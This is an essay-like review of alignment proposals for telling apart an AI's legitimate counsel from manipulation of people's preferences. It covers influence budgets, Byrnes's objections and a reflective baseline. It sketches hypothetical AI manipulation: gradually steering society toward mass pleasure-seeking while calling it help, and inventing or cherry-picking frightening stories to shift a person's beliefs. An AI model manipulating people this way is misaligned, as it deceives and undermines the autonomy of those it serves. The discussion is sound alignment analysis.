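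Kanwal and Tran measure an AI's influence as the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under a baseline. They limit both the distance at each step and the total over time. Suppose an AI tutor gives a child a love of reading that moves her preferences 1 unit from the baseline for 100 weeks. The weekly distances add up to 100, although she changed only once. If the limit on the total is 50, the tutor isn't allowed to give her such a lasting love of reading. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have had the same effect, the distance is zero and the AI tutor stays within both limits.

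The main difficulty is therefore choosing the baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that "no intervention" is the wrong baseline when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. They also say that we can't define alignment for changing preferences without deciding which changes are improvements.

### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that most people's intuitive sense of the difference between good advice and manipulation is very reliable. He thinks we see a person as manipulated when we trace their action back to somebody else's free will rather than their own. If a man tricks you into pressing a button, we think of the press as his doing. But your will has causes too, including your upbringing, your hormones and what you read this morning. The better an AI can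 predict how each of these affects you, the less sense it makes to look for a point where your own will begins. Byrnes adds that whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether we like it.

He reviews several attempts to find a more precise distinction, and thinks none of them solves the problem.

| Proposal | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Penalize the AI for changing what people want at all | Plain facts also change what people want |
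| Have the AI inform people without caring what they end up wanting | To explain something difficult, it has to care what they end up believing, and beliefs affect desires |
| Have the AI avoid large effects on the world | Good advice can have large effects too |
| Teach the AI to recognize good and bad influence as people do | It could gradually change how people judge influence |

The last objection also applies to social norms. Byrnes imagines a future AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible but also wants to respect their norms. It might never break a norm and still lead society, one acceptable step at a time, towards a world where everybody lies on a table taking heroin. This is Gandhi's problem with the pills on a much larger scale. The AI could sincerely describe its actions as helpful counsel.

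One commenter nevertheless thinks a sharp distinction probably exists, because a mind that divides large problems into smaller ones must stop the part working on one problem from rewriting another part's goals. Whatever stops it would be a kind of rule against manipulation. Byrnes replies that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that even if an AI did, each part would start with a definite goal to protect. Elsewhere in the essay, Byrnes says an AI that wants only paperclips can object to anything that would make it stop wanting them, but people are often still working out what they want.

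### What someone would conclude alone

Byrnes considers one baseline that allows for this, which is what a person would eventually conclude on their own with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Under this baseline, an AI is counselling the person if it pushes them towards that conclusion and manipulating them if it pushes them away from it. Byrnes thinks the baseline is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to train the kind of AI he studies to have such an abstract aim.

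The baseline depends on the person as they were before the AI influenced them, so the AI can't improve its score by changing them. It also allows the AI to tell people facts they would have discovered for themselves. Given enough time and evidence, Bob would probably find that the conspiracy theories are false, and Diana would probably decide that she is glad of a push, so the baseline separates the two cases as most of us would.

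Tom's case is more difficult, because a thousand years alone with the founder's writings might only make him more devoted. If it did, an AI that encouraged him to doubt the founder would be manipulating him, and one that sent him a daily quotation from the founder would be counseling him. We could deny that his conditions for reflection are good, but we would first have to judge his standards, as we did with Christman's test.

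The word "alone" is also a problem, because good conditions have to include trying things and perhaps meeting people. That raises Carlsmith's worry about the order of learning again. Suppose Mara would become an egoist if she began with Carlsmith's novel, but would remain an altruist if she began with a year of history. Advice to give her inheritance to a malaria charity would then be manipulation if the baseline began with the novel, and counsel if it began with the history. Byrnes refers to Carlsmith, and also asks whether people would go mad if they reflected forever. These are the problems of coherent extrapolated volition, applied to one person.

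The baseline also considers only where the AI pushes someone, not how. An AI could frighten Bob away from conspiracy theories with invented stories about people whose lives they had ruined. The baseline would count this as counsel, because Bob ends up where his own reflection would have taken him. Christman could object that Bob would have resisted if he had known what the AI was doing, and Mele that the AI had bypassed his judgement. A ban on lying would rule out the invented stories, but the AI could probably find enough true ones, and it could choose which of them Bob heard and when.
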